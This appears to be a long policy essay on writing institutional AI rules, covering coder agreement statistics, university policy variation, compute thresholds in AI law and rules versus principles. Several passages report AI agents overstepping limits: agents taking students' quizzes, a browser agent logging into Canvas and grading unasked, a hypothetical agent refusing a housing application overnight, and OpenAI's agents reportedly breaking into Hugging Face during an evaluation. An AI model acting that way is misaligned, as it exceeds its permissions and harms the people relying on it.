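**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa was 0.395, which implies that the coders would have agreed on about 29% of the cases by chance. Their actual agreement was about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This kappa estimate is uncertain because there were only 75 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.244 to 0.539.

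Most of the disagreements were between neighboring categories. Sixteen of the 32 were over whether something was a potential breach or clearly prohibited, and ten were cases that Poudyal called indeterminate and the second coder called permitted with conditions. If "potential breach" and "clearly prohibited" are combined into one category and everything else into another, the coders agree on 69 of the 75, though chance agreement is also more likely with only two categories. So the finding that about 72% of the classifications went against the student is fairly reliable, but its split into 40.0% and 32.3% is not. The 18.7% for "indeterminate" may well be too high.

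The first round of coding also has a weakness that the kappa doesn't measure. An AI agent, Claude Code, collected evidence and proposed classifications, and Poudyal then checked 201 doubtful ones in a single day, or about three minutes each if the day was ten hours long. Nobody logged how many classifications changed, so it's hard to tell how much the AI's first reading shaped the results.

The disagreement between the coders may matter more to students than any of the percentages. Both coders had the documents and written definitions of each category, yet they differed on more than four in ten cases. A student reading the same pages in good faith, under deadline, could easily reach a different answer from the panel that later judges the essay. The difference between "indeterminate" and "permitted with conditions" may also determine whether a cautious student uses AI at all.

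Students read AI rules less carefully than coders do. In interviews for *It's OK Because* (2026), one student thought that permission to use AI for generating ideas also covered pasting in its text, and others mixed up the rules of different courses. A design course studied in *Participatory, not Punitive* (2026) allowed students "to use AI lightly." One student reread the policy and still wondered how much use that allowed.

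A committee should have at least two people classify each case separately, and preferably a few students as well. If careful readers disagree, the rule probably needs an example, so the committee shouldn't simply take a vote and move on.

### Measuring how much universities differ

Poudyal measures how widely the 20 universities spread across the five categories with an index called normalized Shannon entropy:

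**H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln 5**

Here pᵢ is the share of universities in category i, ln is the natural logarithm, and empty categories add nothing. Dividing by ln 5 makes the index run from 0, when all universities are in one category, to 1, when they are spread evenly over all five.

Suppose 10 universities prohibit something, 5 permit it with conditions, and 5 have no clear answer. The shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Multiplying each share by its natural logarithm and dropping the minus sign gives 0.347 for each, for a total of 1.040. Dividing by ln 5, which is 1.609, gives an H of about 0.65.

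In the study, disclosed rewriting and the disclosed AI paragraph tied for the highest H, at 0.801. University rules conflict on these two cases, because some universities forbid AI until someone permits it, while others allow some uses as long as students disclose them.

H doesn't measure whether the rules are good or even clear. The checked source search has a low H of 0.381 because most of the universities had no answer, not because they had reached a consensus. The index also ignores how far apart the categories are. If 10 universities clearly permitted something and 10 clearly prohibited it, H would be 0.43, lower than in the worked example, although a student who transferred between them could go from full permission to a misconduct charge. A high H may simply mean that universities deliberately made different choices, which they are entitled to do.

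The formula is arguably more useful within one university. If 20 students classify the same case under the same documents and split 10, 5 and 5, H is again about 0.65, but the spread now comes from students reading the same rules differently rather than from institutions making different choices.

### Why counting policies or words isn't enough

Checking whether each institution has a policy, or counting the words in it, is a quicker way to survey policies than a case test. Illingworth (2026) did both in *What UK university AI policies actually do*, then checked the word counts by reading a sample closely.

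On February 16, 2026, Illingworth ran an automated search for AI policies at 163 degree-awarding UK institutions and found publicly available ones at 96. Another 39 had web addresses that returned no AI policy. Some of those pages had moved or disappeared, and others now held unrelated content. The search found nothing for the remaining 28.

Some of the 67 probably do have policies, either behind a login or on pages the software couldn't read, so the share of institutions with no rules is probably below 41%. A dead link is still worth recording in a case test, because if the committee can't find its own guidance, students probably won't either.

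Illingworth counted words in the policies using a list of 34 terms about detection and punishment, such as "plagiarism" and "penalty," and a list of 43 terms about education and support. By this measure, 83 of the 96 policies (86%) were mainly educational. Illingworth then read 19 closely, chosen for variety, and judged the word count misleading for 12 of them, because eight were mostly about detecting misconduct and four presented compliance procedures in educational language.

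Loughborough University's policy, for instance, often uses phrases like "good scholarship," but its procedure requires students to save the AI's outputs, write an acknowledgment, describe the use and reference the AI. Illingworth sees this as gathering evidence for a possible misconduct case. Illingworth was the only coder, and someone else might see a disclosure rule that makes clear what students must do. Either way, a policy can use the word "learning" often without making clear whether a student may use an AI outline.

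### AI agents that do the coursework

In all of Poudyal's cases, the student still hands in the work, but an AI agent can do that too. With a student's login, it can open the learning platform (the site, such as Canvas or Blackboard, where a university posts readings and quizzes), find out what is due, do it and submit it. A policy written for chatbots may not address this.

More warnings came in fall 2025. In September the University of Missouri System (2025) alerted staff to a "Homework Help" button in Google's Chrome browser that could scan a page and answer quiz questions. In October the Modern Language Association (MLA), an American body for scholars of language and literature, issued a statement on AI agents. Two members of its task force discuss the statement in the MLA's *Educational Technologies and AI Agents* (2025). In November, California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic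 Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) relayed reports from community college faculty that agents could complete Canvas quizzes, discussions and assignments.

In February 2026 a product called Einstein offered to do a student's whole course. According to 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?*, its website advertised that it would attend lectures, write papers, take tests and join discussions. The developer soon took the site down after a cease-and-desist letter from Instructure, which owns Canvas, according to an Inside Higher Ed report excerpted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2026). This made little difference, because general-purpose agents could already do much of the same work. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* describes a demonstration in which OpenAI's agent checked the to-do list in Canvas, took a quiz and wrote a short assignment.

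Universities hoped that the platforms would block agents, and a Foothill College (2025) faculty committee proposed asking Instructure to do so. But in *The Latest Front in the Battle for Academic Integrity*, Gore and Burrett (2025) explained that an agent's activity looks identical to a student's, so no platform could reliably detect or block one, and any short-term response would have to come from institutional policy. Both work for Anthology, the company behind Blackboard, which has an interest in handing the problem to its customers. Still, Carleton University's *November Spotlight on AI in Teaching and Learning* also described agents as undetectable on the platform the university uses.

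It is tempting to assume that old rules cover all this. Anna Mills, an English professor on the MLA's task force, told 404 Media that using Einstein is plainly cheating, but added that this is "not obvious to us" because it seems like just another tool. California Virtual Campus advises colleges to make their honesty policies cover AI agents and "digital impersonation" explicitly. A case test can show whether a particular college needs to. Here are five invented cases, with the older rules that many universities have:

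| Case | Older rule that might apply | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A student gives an agent a password, and it takes the weekly quizzes. | Bans on impersonation and on sharing passwords | Whether software can "impersonate" anyone, and whether sharing a password carries an academic penalty |
| A student's agent reads the course site and lists the week's deadlines. | Ban on sharing passwords | Whether anyone meant to forbid this |
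| A student asks an agent to "check my coursework," and it submits a half-finished quiz. | Ban on unauthorized help | Whether the student is responsible for something they didn't ask for |
| A student uses the browser's help button on an ungraded practice quiz. | Perhaps none | Whether integrity rules cover ungraded work |
| An instructor has an agent grade essays. | Rules on grading and student records | Whether the instructor must check every grade |

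The half-finished quiz seems plausible, since the University of Missouri System also mentions a report that the agentic browser Comet logged into Canvas and began grading and writing feedback unasked. The practice quiz matters because, as McMaster University points out, many online assessments exist to give students practice, and students who leave them to an agent lose it even if no grade is at stake.

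The grading case shows the risk of banning "AI agents" outright. A university could easily ban a tool it had paid for. Instructure, for example, sells its own agent for use in Canvas, and said more than 30,000 educators were already using the agent.

Agent cases also need to state whose login the agent used, what it had permission to do, and whether the student saw the work before the agent submitted it. Poudyal's cases leave these facts out. If the student didn't see the work, a disclosure rule may fail too, because a student can't accurately describe help they didn't see.

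### The critique of SUNY's policy

The State University of New York (SUNY) adopted a systemwide AI policy on April 30, 2026, about half a year after most of these warnings. The SUNY Board of Trustees' *Minutes of a Meeting* (2026) records a 14-minute special meeting for which the trustees waived the usual seven days' notice. The chancellor said, however, that SUNY had sought comments while drafting the policy. The policy applies to the state-operated campuses, and the trustees recommended it to the community colleges. Campuses have until the end of the year to write or update their own guidelines, according to EdTech Magazine's *What SUNY's Systemwide AI Policy Means for Public University IT Leaders* (2026).

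The newsletter On EdTech argues that SUNY's AI policy is "governing yesterday's AI." The policy defines an AI system partly by its use of inference to "formulate options for information or action," which suggests a tool that proposes options and a person who picks one. An agent acts without waiting for anyone to pick. The policy also makes people ultimately accountable for what AI systems do, which the newsletter considers meaningless in practice when a system makes thousands of small decisions that nobody reviews. The policy doesn't distinguish between a person who approves each output before it takes effect and one who supervises a system that is already running.

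The objection to the definition is the weaker of the two. The phrase was in the U.S. Code by 2020, before ChatGPT, and is also in the New York State definition quoted in SUNY Geneseo's *Statement on AI*. Both definitions also cover systems that make "decisions influencing real or virtual environments." An agent that submits a quiz does that, so if SUNY adopted the rest of the wording, its policy covers agents. Some university policies, such as NYIT's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Usage Policy*, avoid the question by naming agents. But that only settles whether the policy applies, and people also need to know what they may do with an agent.

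The objection about accountability is harder to answer. Suppose an AI agent in a registrar's office changes the wrong student's record overnight. Under SUNY's principle a human is accountable, but that could be the employee who started the agent, the manager who approved it or the official who bought it. A campus that tested its draft guidelines on this case would see that it had to specify which one is accountable.

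The systemwide policy probably doesn't settle the case of the student whose agent takes the weekly quizzes. According to On EdTech, the words "cheating," "integrity" and "assessment" don't appear in it, and it leaves teaching decisions to campuses and their faculty. That may be fine, since a campus's own integrity rules may adequately cover the quizzes. But the newsletter objects that students then face different rules in neighboring courses. A campus can check for this by testing the quiz case against the rules of every course in one degree program. If the answers differ and nobody can explain why, the campus guidelines are a good place to set a default.

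## Deciding what the rule covers

Once a committee knows which cases its rules leave open, it has to decide what the new rule applies to. The rule can name a product such as ChatGPT, describe a function such as writing text, or set a duty that applies whatever software someone uses. A product name is easy to understand but may be useless next year. A general description lasts longer, but people can reasonably disagree about what it includes. European lawmakers faced this trade-off in telecommunications long before chatbots.

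### Neutral definitions in telecommunications law

In 2002 the European Union adopted a directive covering all kinds of communications networks. Phone, cable and mobile companies were starting to sell similar services over different equipment, and separate rules for each could have favored some of them. So the directive defined a network by its function, as roughly any system that carries signals by electromagnetic means, whatever the signals contain. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that this definition later covered many technologies as they appeared.

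The same directive defined a communications service as one consisting "wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals." This definition names no technology either, and it fit ordinary phone companies. Then Skype began offering calls through software that ran over other companies' networks. Callers could use it like a phone line, but it was hard to say that Skype conveyed the signals. Meyers and colleagues treat internet calling as having fallen outside the definition, so traditional phone companies had obligations that their new competitors did not. However, in 2019 the EU's highest court held that Skype's paid calls to ordinary phone numbers fell inside it. A new directive, adopted in 2018, removed the distinction.

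The drafters had avoided naming a technology but had assumed that whoever sells a call also carries it. A university makes the same kind of mistake if it writes a rule about text "obtained from an outside AI service." The rule names no product, but it doesn't cover text from a model that a student runs on a laptop.

### What neutrality gains and what it costs

People mean several things by "technology-neutral." Meyers and colleagues distinguish between giving equal treatment to technologies that do the same job, writing laws that survive technical change without constant amendment, and not steering innovation. The British legal scholar Chris Reed likewise separates making a law last from leaving room for inventors. These aims can conflict, because a rule that lets companies try anything may need amending once one of them tries something harmful.

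For a university or an agency, equal treatment and durability matter most. Two students who get the same help from different AI programs should face the same rule, and neither should be able to escape it by switching programs. A rule that treats all programs alike also needs fewer revisions.

The most common criticism of neutral rules is that they are vague. In a 2021 review of the research, Puhakainen and Väyrynen found that people apply the idea of neutrality ambiguously, that it lacks a theoretical basis and can be expensive to enforce, and that regulators can misuse it. Broad wording also reduces legal certainty, because it makes it harder to know in advance whether an act is allowed. Meyers and colleagues add that general rules may burden small firms more than large ones, since each firm has to work out what the rule means for its own product. Such rules probably also burden a new student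 more than a professor who sits on the disciplinary panel.

Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch legal scholar, has suggested ways to make neutral law workable, including legislating at several levels, interpreting laws by their purpose, and adding sunset clauses. The top level can stay general while a lower one names today's products. Neutral rules can also be quite precise, as the stopping-distance rule for cars showed, so they don't have to reduce certainty.

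The criticism that neutral wording hides political choices is harder to answer. Suppose a faculty senate votes that students "must not gain an unfair advantage from software." The senate has avoided deciding whether it is unfair to pay $200 a month for a better model than one's classmates can afford, so three people on a disciplinary panel will have to decide, probably in private. Legislatures do the same when they pass general duties and leave an agency or a standards body to decide what those duties mean. Paul Ohm, an American law professor, argues that technology-specific laws are often better because legislators have to come back and debate them again.

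Neutral wording also doesn't protect a rule that has lost its political support. Colorado's AI Act named no product, but the legislature repealed it before it took effect.

### How neutral the EU's AI Act is

The European Commission presented its 2021 proposal for the AI Act as both technology-neutral and future-proof. A 2025 legal analysis examined whether the first quality led to the second. It covered nine policy documents that explicitly mentioned neutrality or future-proofing, including the final Act, and assessed the Act using three tests.

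| Test | What should help the Act last | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Can its scope take in new kinds of AI? | A broad definition of an AI system, and separate rules for general-purpose models | An original design built around each system's intended use |
| Can regulators anticipate new risks? | Tiers of risk, and supervised trials before products reach the market | A mostly fixed list of high-risk areas, duties limited to foreseeable risks, and standards written largely by industry |
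| Will supervision and enforcement last? | A central AI Office, regular reviews, and powers to amend parts of the Act | Amendments without a full parliamentary debate, and political pressure to deregulate |

The analysis concludes that adding a chapter on general-purpose models made the Act more future-proof, because without it the Act would have been badly out of date from the start. The original proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, such as screening job applicants, and ChatGPT had no single intended use. When negotiators added the chapter, France, Germany and Italy objected that the Act should regulate applications and not technology. Their objection had some merit by strict standards of neutrality, but on the analysis's view, a provision should be assessed by whether it widens or narrows the law's reach as technology changes.

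That conclusion rests partly on the choice of tests. If breadth counts as future-proofing, adding a new category to a law will nearly always count as an improvement. Since most of the Act had yet to apply, the analysis was also limited to its potential to last. Still, it is hard to argue that a law on AI would have aged better by leaving out the models behind ChatGPT.

Meyers and colleagues worry about the same chapter for a different reason. The Act now assumes that one company makes a model, another builds a system around it, and an organization uses the system. Many products don't work like this. One product may combine several companies' models, and a small model may have learned from a large one made by somebody else. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run online catalogs of other companies' models, with more than 1,700 listed in Microsoft's. It is unclear whether the Act treats the operators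 of these catalogs as distributors, providers, suppliers or none of these.

Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input, and both have an interest in how the Act treats those catalogs. But the gaps do exist. For example, the developer of a general-purpose model below the Act's main threshold has no specific duty to report a serious incident, even if someone dies when another company's product uses the model. Any duty to report falls on the company that built the product.

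The two criticisms are compatible. Negotiators were right to add a category that the first draft had missed, but they may still have described the industry too rigidly. An agency can make a similar mistake on a smaller scale by assigning separate duties to the technology office that approves a tool, the department that buys it, and the employee who uses it. An employee who connects a personal AI agent to a work email account has done all three jobs, but the policy may assign that employee only the duties of a user.

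### How technical thresholds go out of date

Some rules apply only above a technical number. For AI models, lawmakers have chosen training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. A common estimate is:

**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁵, operations. The main threshold in the EU's AI Act is also 10²⁵. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) uses a threshold ten times higher.

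| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Effect of crossing it | The law presumes "high-impact capabilities," and the developer must notify the Commission | The model is a "frontier model" by definition |
| Can the developer contest this? | Yes, but the Act expects success only "exceptionally" | No |
| A powerful model below the threshold | The Commission can still add it to the category | The duties for frontier models don't apply |
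| Who can change the number | The Commission | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |

Compute has practical advantages. According to Meyers and colleagues, its supporters argue that a developer can measure it objectively and early, and that outsiders can verify it. A developer can estimate compute before training, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to favor definitions that developers can apply before training and that others can check. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models. The best-known early evidence is a 2020 paper on "scaling laws" by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and others. Kaplan and McCandlish later cofounded Anthropic.

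In December 2026, Kaplan and McCandlish both published evidence against relying on the threshold. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. McCandlish added that these included some of the models that had advanced the state of the art, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figures include the later stages of training. They are therefore comparable with SB 53's count. One reply there cautioned that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

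The California threshold seems to rest on a forecast that turned out wrong. In March 2025, while the state was still working on its law, Anthropic said that its Sonnet 3.7 model was below 10²⁶ operations but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note posted by Willison (2025). It was reasonable to set the threshold there if one expected the best models to pass it soon. Developers then found ways to get more capability from each operation.

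A company with one model above the threshold must publish a safety framework if its revenue is over $500 million, but the framework need cover only its frontier models. The California Legislature encouraged developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the threshold, but did not require it. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation.

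Models can also gain ability after training, while in use, and neither law counts the computing power used then. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores, for example, varied enormously with the test setup, though its training compute was the same. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This is only indirect evidence of gains during use, because these models also had extra training.

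Anthropic's remedy since June 2026 has been to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. This would help for a while. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year. The time until a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations needs only 10²⁵ is:

**t = ln 10 / ln g**

If the requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year, a tenfold cut lasts about 2.1 years. If it falls to a sixth, the cut lasts about 1.3 years. These rates are only illustrations, but at either one, a tenfold cut may not last much longer than a university committee takes to finish its work.

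A lower threshold also catches more companies. In October the venture investor David Sacks criticized a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵, arguing that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley," as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. As computing gets cheaper, startups can afford training runs that only the largest companies could afford a few years earlier. So a fixed threshold can become too high to cover the most efficient developers and too low to exclude small companies. SB 53's revenue test would address part of Sacks's objection, because it limits the law's heaviest duties to large developers.

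Other measures have their own gaps. Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users, which is technology-neutral, easier to count and harder to manipulate. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation, so this measure might have missed them too. Kaplan's article mostly discusses another measure, a model's loss, which shows how well the model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan notes that this loss doesn't depend on the later stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

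Whatever measure lawmakers choose, they can at least make the threshold easy to change. The EU did this better than California because the Commission can adjust the AI Act's threshold without new legislation, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change to the legislature. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, four weeks after Anthropic's disclosure.

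Few universities count training operations, but many institutions use other thresholds. An agency might require a risk review for any software contract over $50,000, because expensive systems used to be the ones that affected the public. But an employee can now pay $20 a month for a chatbot that drafts hundreds of decisions. If the drafter had recorded that price was a stand-in for effect on the public, a reviewer would quickly see that it no longer identifies the systems that need review.

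### When AI is part of ordinary software

Meyers and colleagues point out that a rule against ChatGPT doesn't cover Microsoft's Copilot, although Copilot runs on OpenAI's GPT models. A student can therefore easily get much the same help from Copilot. The university can add Copilot to its list, but it will have to add the next product too.

Replacing the name with "generative AI" makes the rule too broad. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so a student who looks up the date of a treaty may well have used generative AI. If a course requires students to disclose all AI use, nearly every student would have to disclose it on every essay, and the instructor would learn almost nothing from the disclosures. If the course bans AI entirely, even a careful student risks breaking the rule by searching the web.

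People may also not know which model they used. A single product can send each question to whichever of several models is likely to answer it best. An honest user then couldn't complete a disclosure form that requires the model's name and version.

A rule usually works better if it describes what the software contributed. The same assistant in a word processor may correct a comma, shorten a paragraph and write the next one, and instructors see these uses very differently. Policies in the Texas syllabi Chirikov studied were far more likely to forbid AI for drafting than for proofreading. A rule that names the assistant has to treat all three uses alike. A rule such as "do not submit sentences that software composed" allows the comma and forbids the new paragraph, but it would need an example to settle whether the shortened paragraph is allowed.

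Rules about confidential data should still name specific services. Whether a law firm may put a client's documents into a particular service depends on the firm's contract with the provider, and sometimes on the type of account. A list of approved services is much safer than a rule like "Use only secure AI tools," which would leave each lawyer to read the contract.

If the rule lists only forbidden tools, staff may use any new tool until someone notices it. A list of approved tools protects data better because someone must check each new tool first, but staff may wait months for a useful product and meanwhile use it unofficially. An approved list can also fall behind when an update adds an AI assistant to a word processor that the firm approved years ago. The firm should approve particular features and accounts, and require a new check when a supplier adds AI.

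### Rules that apply whether or not anyone used AI

A university can avoid some of these definitions by controlling the conditions students work under. In 2025 the University of Sydney began dividing its assessments into "secure" ones, which staff supervise, and "open" ones, where students may generally use AI. In a supervised exam without devices, it doesn't matter whether the forbidden help would come from a chatbot, a word processor or a friend. Better models don't make this rule obsolete, though smaller and better-hidden devices might.

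The extra work falls first on staff. In a course with 300 students, a two-hour written exam with one supervisor for every 50 students takes 12 hours of supervision, while 15-minute oral exams take 75 hours of an examiner's time, before breaks and scheduling. This will be hardest in large courses with few teachers, and those teachers may respond by setting fewer assignments.

Supervision can also create difficulties for students. Someone who lives far from campus or looks after a child may struggle to attend at a fixed time. A student with a disability may need software that the exam room doesn't allow, so the university still has to decide which tools to permit. Supervision also works better for tasks that fit into a few hours. A supervised exam can show whether a student understands a statistical method, but it is a poor way to assess a dissertation. A university could instead supervise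 a discussion of the dissertation, which would show whether the student understands it but wouldn't prove who wrote each sentence.

Research conferences can't supervise their authors as they write. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has instead limited how many papers each person may submit to its 2027 meeting. Submissions were growing quickly even before AI could help much with research. The organizers write that AI can now produce "paper-shaped objects" for people who can't check the claims in them, and that there are too few qualified reviewers to read everything. The organizers can enforce a limit on submissions without having to prove how anyone wrote a paper.

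ICLR's author guidelines set two limits. Nobody may be an author on more than 20 papers, or on more than one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. A qualified reviewer must have at least one accepted paper at a listed conference or journal. If authors are still over a limit at the final deadline, the organizers reject the excess papers at random.

The one-paper limit affects far more people. It covers roughly the submissions with no author on the reviewing committee, which made up about 20% of submissions to ICLR's 2026 conference. About 40% of those papers came from authors who had submitted several of them. The limit could therefore have affected about 8% of all submissions, though it would have removed fewer because each author could keep one. The organizers had already rejected a quarter of the papers with no author on the committee without full review. The rest were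 accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee, but the organizers say that many were excellent.

By contrast, fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers in 2026, and nobody had more than 20 accepted. The organizers concede that 20 is not a reasonable number for one person and that they could have set the limit much lower. They set it high because junior researchers can't always control which papers the head of their group expects to join. The limit is also meant to stop senior researchers from adding their names to large numbers of newcomers' papers to get them around the one-paper limit.

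The rule mainly burdens newcomers and experienced researchers from other fields. A doctoral student who wrote two good papers without AI, and has no qualified coauthor, can submit only one, while an established researcher could submit 20 that AI largely wrote. The student also has a reason to offer authorship to a qualified researcher who did none of the work. ICLR acknowledges the risk of such "gift authorships" and asks people to report them, but one researcher could still accept them on 20 papers.

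The limits also don't replace rules on AI, since ICLR still requires a statement on AI use with every paper. They only make the number of submissions depend less on how well AI can write. The conference will announce its decisions on December 9, 2026, and plans to share data on how the limits worked.

### One clause drafted three ways

Suppose a city housing office wants a rule about letters that refuse someone a home. It could write the clause in any of these ways:

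- **Naming a tool:** "Staff may not use ChatGPT to write refusal letters."
- **Naming a function:** "If software composed any part of a refusal letter, a member of staff must read the whole letter and approve it before it goes out."
- **Naming a duty:** "The official who signs a refusal letter must be able to explain the decision and is responsible for every statement in the letter."

The office can test them on three cases. In the first, an official pastes notes into ChatGPT and edits the draft. In the second, the assistant built into the word processor rewrites two paragraphs, and the official accepts the changes with a click. In the third, an AI agent reads the file overnight, refuses the application, and sends the letter with the official's electronic signature.

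| | Chatbot | Built-in assistant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool** | Forbidden, but a rival chatbot is allowed | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| **Function** | Allowed if the official reads and approves the letter | The same, if rewriting counts as composing | A breach, because nobody read the letter |
| **Duty** | Allowed if the official can explain the decision | The same | Covered, but it is unclear whether the official "signed" |

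The ban on ChatGPT works worst. It prohibits what the most careful of the three officials did, even though that official edited the draft, and it probably allows the agent to refuse someone a home overnight while the staff are asleep.

The function clause handles the agent best because it requires a step before the letter goes out. Its weak point is the word "composed," because an official might think that a rewritten paragraph doesn't count. The office would be wise to say that it does. Read literally, the clause also covers the standard paragraphs that an old mail-merge program inserts, but that does little harm here, since someone should read those letters too.

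The duty clause will probably last longest, because it would apply just as well to a letter that a junior colleague drafted by hand. However, a breach may go unnoticed until the applicant complains, perhaps weeks later. The official could then open the file, work out a plausible explanation and claim to have known it all along. In the agent's case, the clause makes somebody responsible but doesn't settle whether that is the official whose signature the agent used or the manager who switched it on. SUNY's policy has the same problem.

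For this office, a combination would work better than any of the three: "Before a refusal letter goes out, a named official must read it, approve it and be able to explain the decision. That official is responsible for the letter, whoever or whatever drafted it." This version applies whether or not software composed the letter, so the office no longer has to define composing. It takes more staff time, because somebody now has to read even the routine letters. An official could still approve 200 letters in ten minutes without reading them, and changing the clause's scope won't prevent that.

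## Choosing between principles and detailed rules

The housing office's clause requires an official to "be able to explain" a refusal but does not define what counts as an explanation. The office could let whoever hears the applicant's complaint decide, or it could list the facts an official must be able to give. A list takes longer to write than a general standard but is quicker to apply.

### What each kind of rule costs

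In the best-known economic analysis of this choice, *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) calls detailed rules "rules" and principles "standards." The two differ in when someone decides what is allowed. If a university lists acceptable uses of AI, a committee decides whether an AI-generated outline is allowed before any student acts. If the university only requires "honest work," each student has to guess, and a panel decides afterward.

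Detailed rules typically take more work to write, while principles tend to take more work to interpret and apply. So a detailed rule is worth writing when the same question comes up often, because the committee does the work once and everyone else saves time. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can easily find out what it requires, as a student finishing an essay at midnight can by checking a list.

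A simplified version of the comparison is that a detailed rule pays if:

**n × L × s > K**

Here K is the extra hours it takes to write a detailed rule instead of a principle, s is the hours the rule saves each time someone applies it, n is the number of times someone applies it per month, and L is the number of months it still fits. Suppose a detailed rule takes 240 hours longer to write than a principle and saves a disciplinary panel half an hour per case. The rule makes up for the extra writing time after 480 cases, which takes a year at 40 cases a month.

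### What rapid change does to the balance

New models shorten L, the time a detailed rule continues to fit. In the example, a detailed rule that takes 240 hours of work saves 720 hours if it fits for three years, but only 160 if it fits for eight months, which is less than the time spent on it.

Even this overstates the detailed rule's value, because institutions rarely replace a rule on the day it stops fitting. Suppose it fits for 18 months and then stays in force for another six, during which each case takes two extra hours of appeals and corrections. The rule saves 480 hours over the two years, but the extra work in the last six months takes 480, so the university saves no time overall by drafting it. Clarity makes this worse, because people can easily find and follow the outdated rule.

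However, the spread of AI also raises n, the number of times a rule is applied, mostly because students have to apply it whenever they wonder whether something is allowed, not because disciplinary panels do. If a clear list saves each of 20,000 students ten minutes a term, that is about 3,300 hours, so even a list that lasts one term is worth the extra drafting. Rapid change is therefore a much better reason to use principles for rare questions than for common ones.

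| | The right answer keeps changing | The right answer is stable |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people ask** | "May AI shorten my paragraphs?" A detailed list that is easy to replace | "Must the sources I cite exist?" A permanent detailed rule |
| **Few people ask** | "May an AI agent interview people for my dissertation?" A principle, and a named person to ask | "May I name an AI system as my coauthor?" Either, since it will take little work |

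Principles need upkeep too, because the guidance and past decisions that build up around them can become outdated. A 2024 decision about what counts as "honest work" may have been based on a chatbot that could barely do the assignment. The principle still holds, but a student who relies on that decision could be wrong about what is allowed.

### When people can tell what a principle requires

How hard a principle is to apply depends on what people already understand by it. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, examined this in British finance. The regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority, had eleven broad principles, such as treating customers fairly, and a handbook of several thousand pages. Black argues that precise wording creates certainty only up to a point, because long rules develop gaps and contradictions. Certainty depends more on whether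 the people who write a rule, follow it and judge breaches of it agree on what it means.

On London's junior stock market, for example, the rules didn't specify how much of a company had to be on sale to the public. The exchange expected at least 10%, and advisers who dealt with it regularly knew that, but someone who had only read the rules would not. Similarly, "appropriate use of AI" may be clear to a student whose friends took the course last year but useless to one who has just transferred. People unfamiliar with a set of rules can disagree a lot, as Poudyal's two coders did.

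The best argument for principles is that they can cover things nobody foresaw. Five Citigroup traders in London used a program to sell €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. This disrupted several markets for days. The traders had broken no specific rule, because nobody had imagined the strategy, but the FSA fined Citigroup £4 million and took £9.96 million in profits because the firm had breached two principles, on due care and on managing risk. The FSA had to show that the firm was at fault before it could impose a penalty. A university that punishes students under a principle should have to do the same, especially since most students, unlike Citigroup, can't afford lawyers.

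Black thinks principles cannot last if the regulator punishes every breach. People who risk a penalty for guessing wrong demand detailed rules, and the principles turn back into a list. The uncertainty can also make people more cautious than the regulator intended. A university that treats every misreading of "use AI responsibly" as misconduct should expect students to ask for a list of rules or avoid AI even where it would help them.

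Guidance can supply the detail, but the FSA issued so much, in speeches as well as documents, that firms worried they had missed some. Its approach to guidance written by industry groups was better. Once the FSA had confirmed the guidance, firms could use it as a "shield" against enforcement, but the FSA would not use it as a "sword" against firms that did something else. A university could promise the same about its guidance page. It would not penalize students who followed the page as it stood at the time, and those who departed from it could still try to show that their work was honest.

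The financial crisis badly damaged the reputation of principles-based regulation, but *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) notes that detailed rules did not do much better. An earlier article by Black recommends using principles to cover gaps in detailed rules, and adding detailed rules where a principle needs support.

### Old duties and invented citations

The legal profession is a good test of whether principles last, because its general duties are much older than chatbots, and courts explain in public how they apply those duties. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, publishes model rules of conduct that states adapt into binding ones. Its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024 is guidance on how those rules apply to generative AI.

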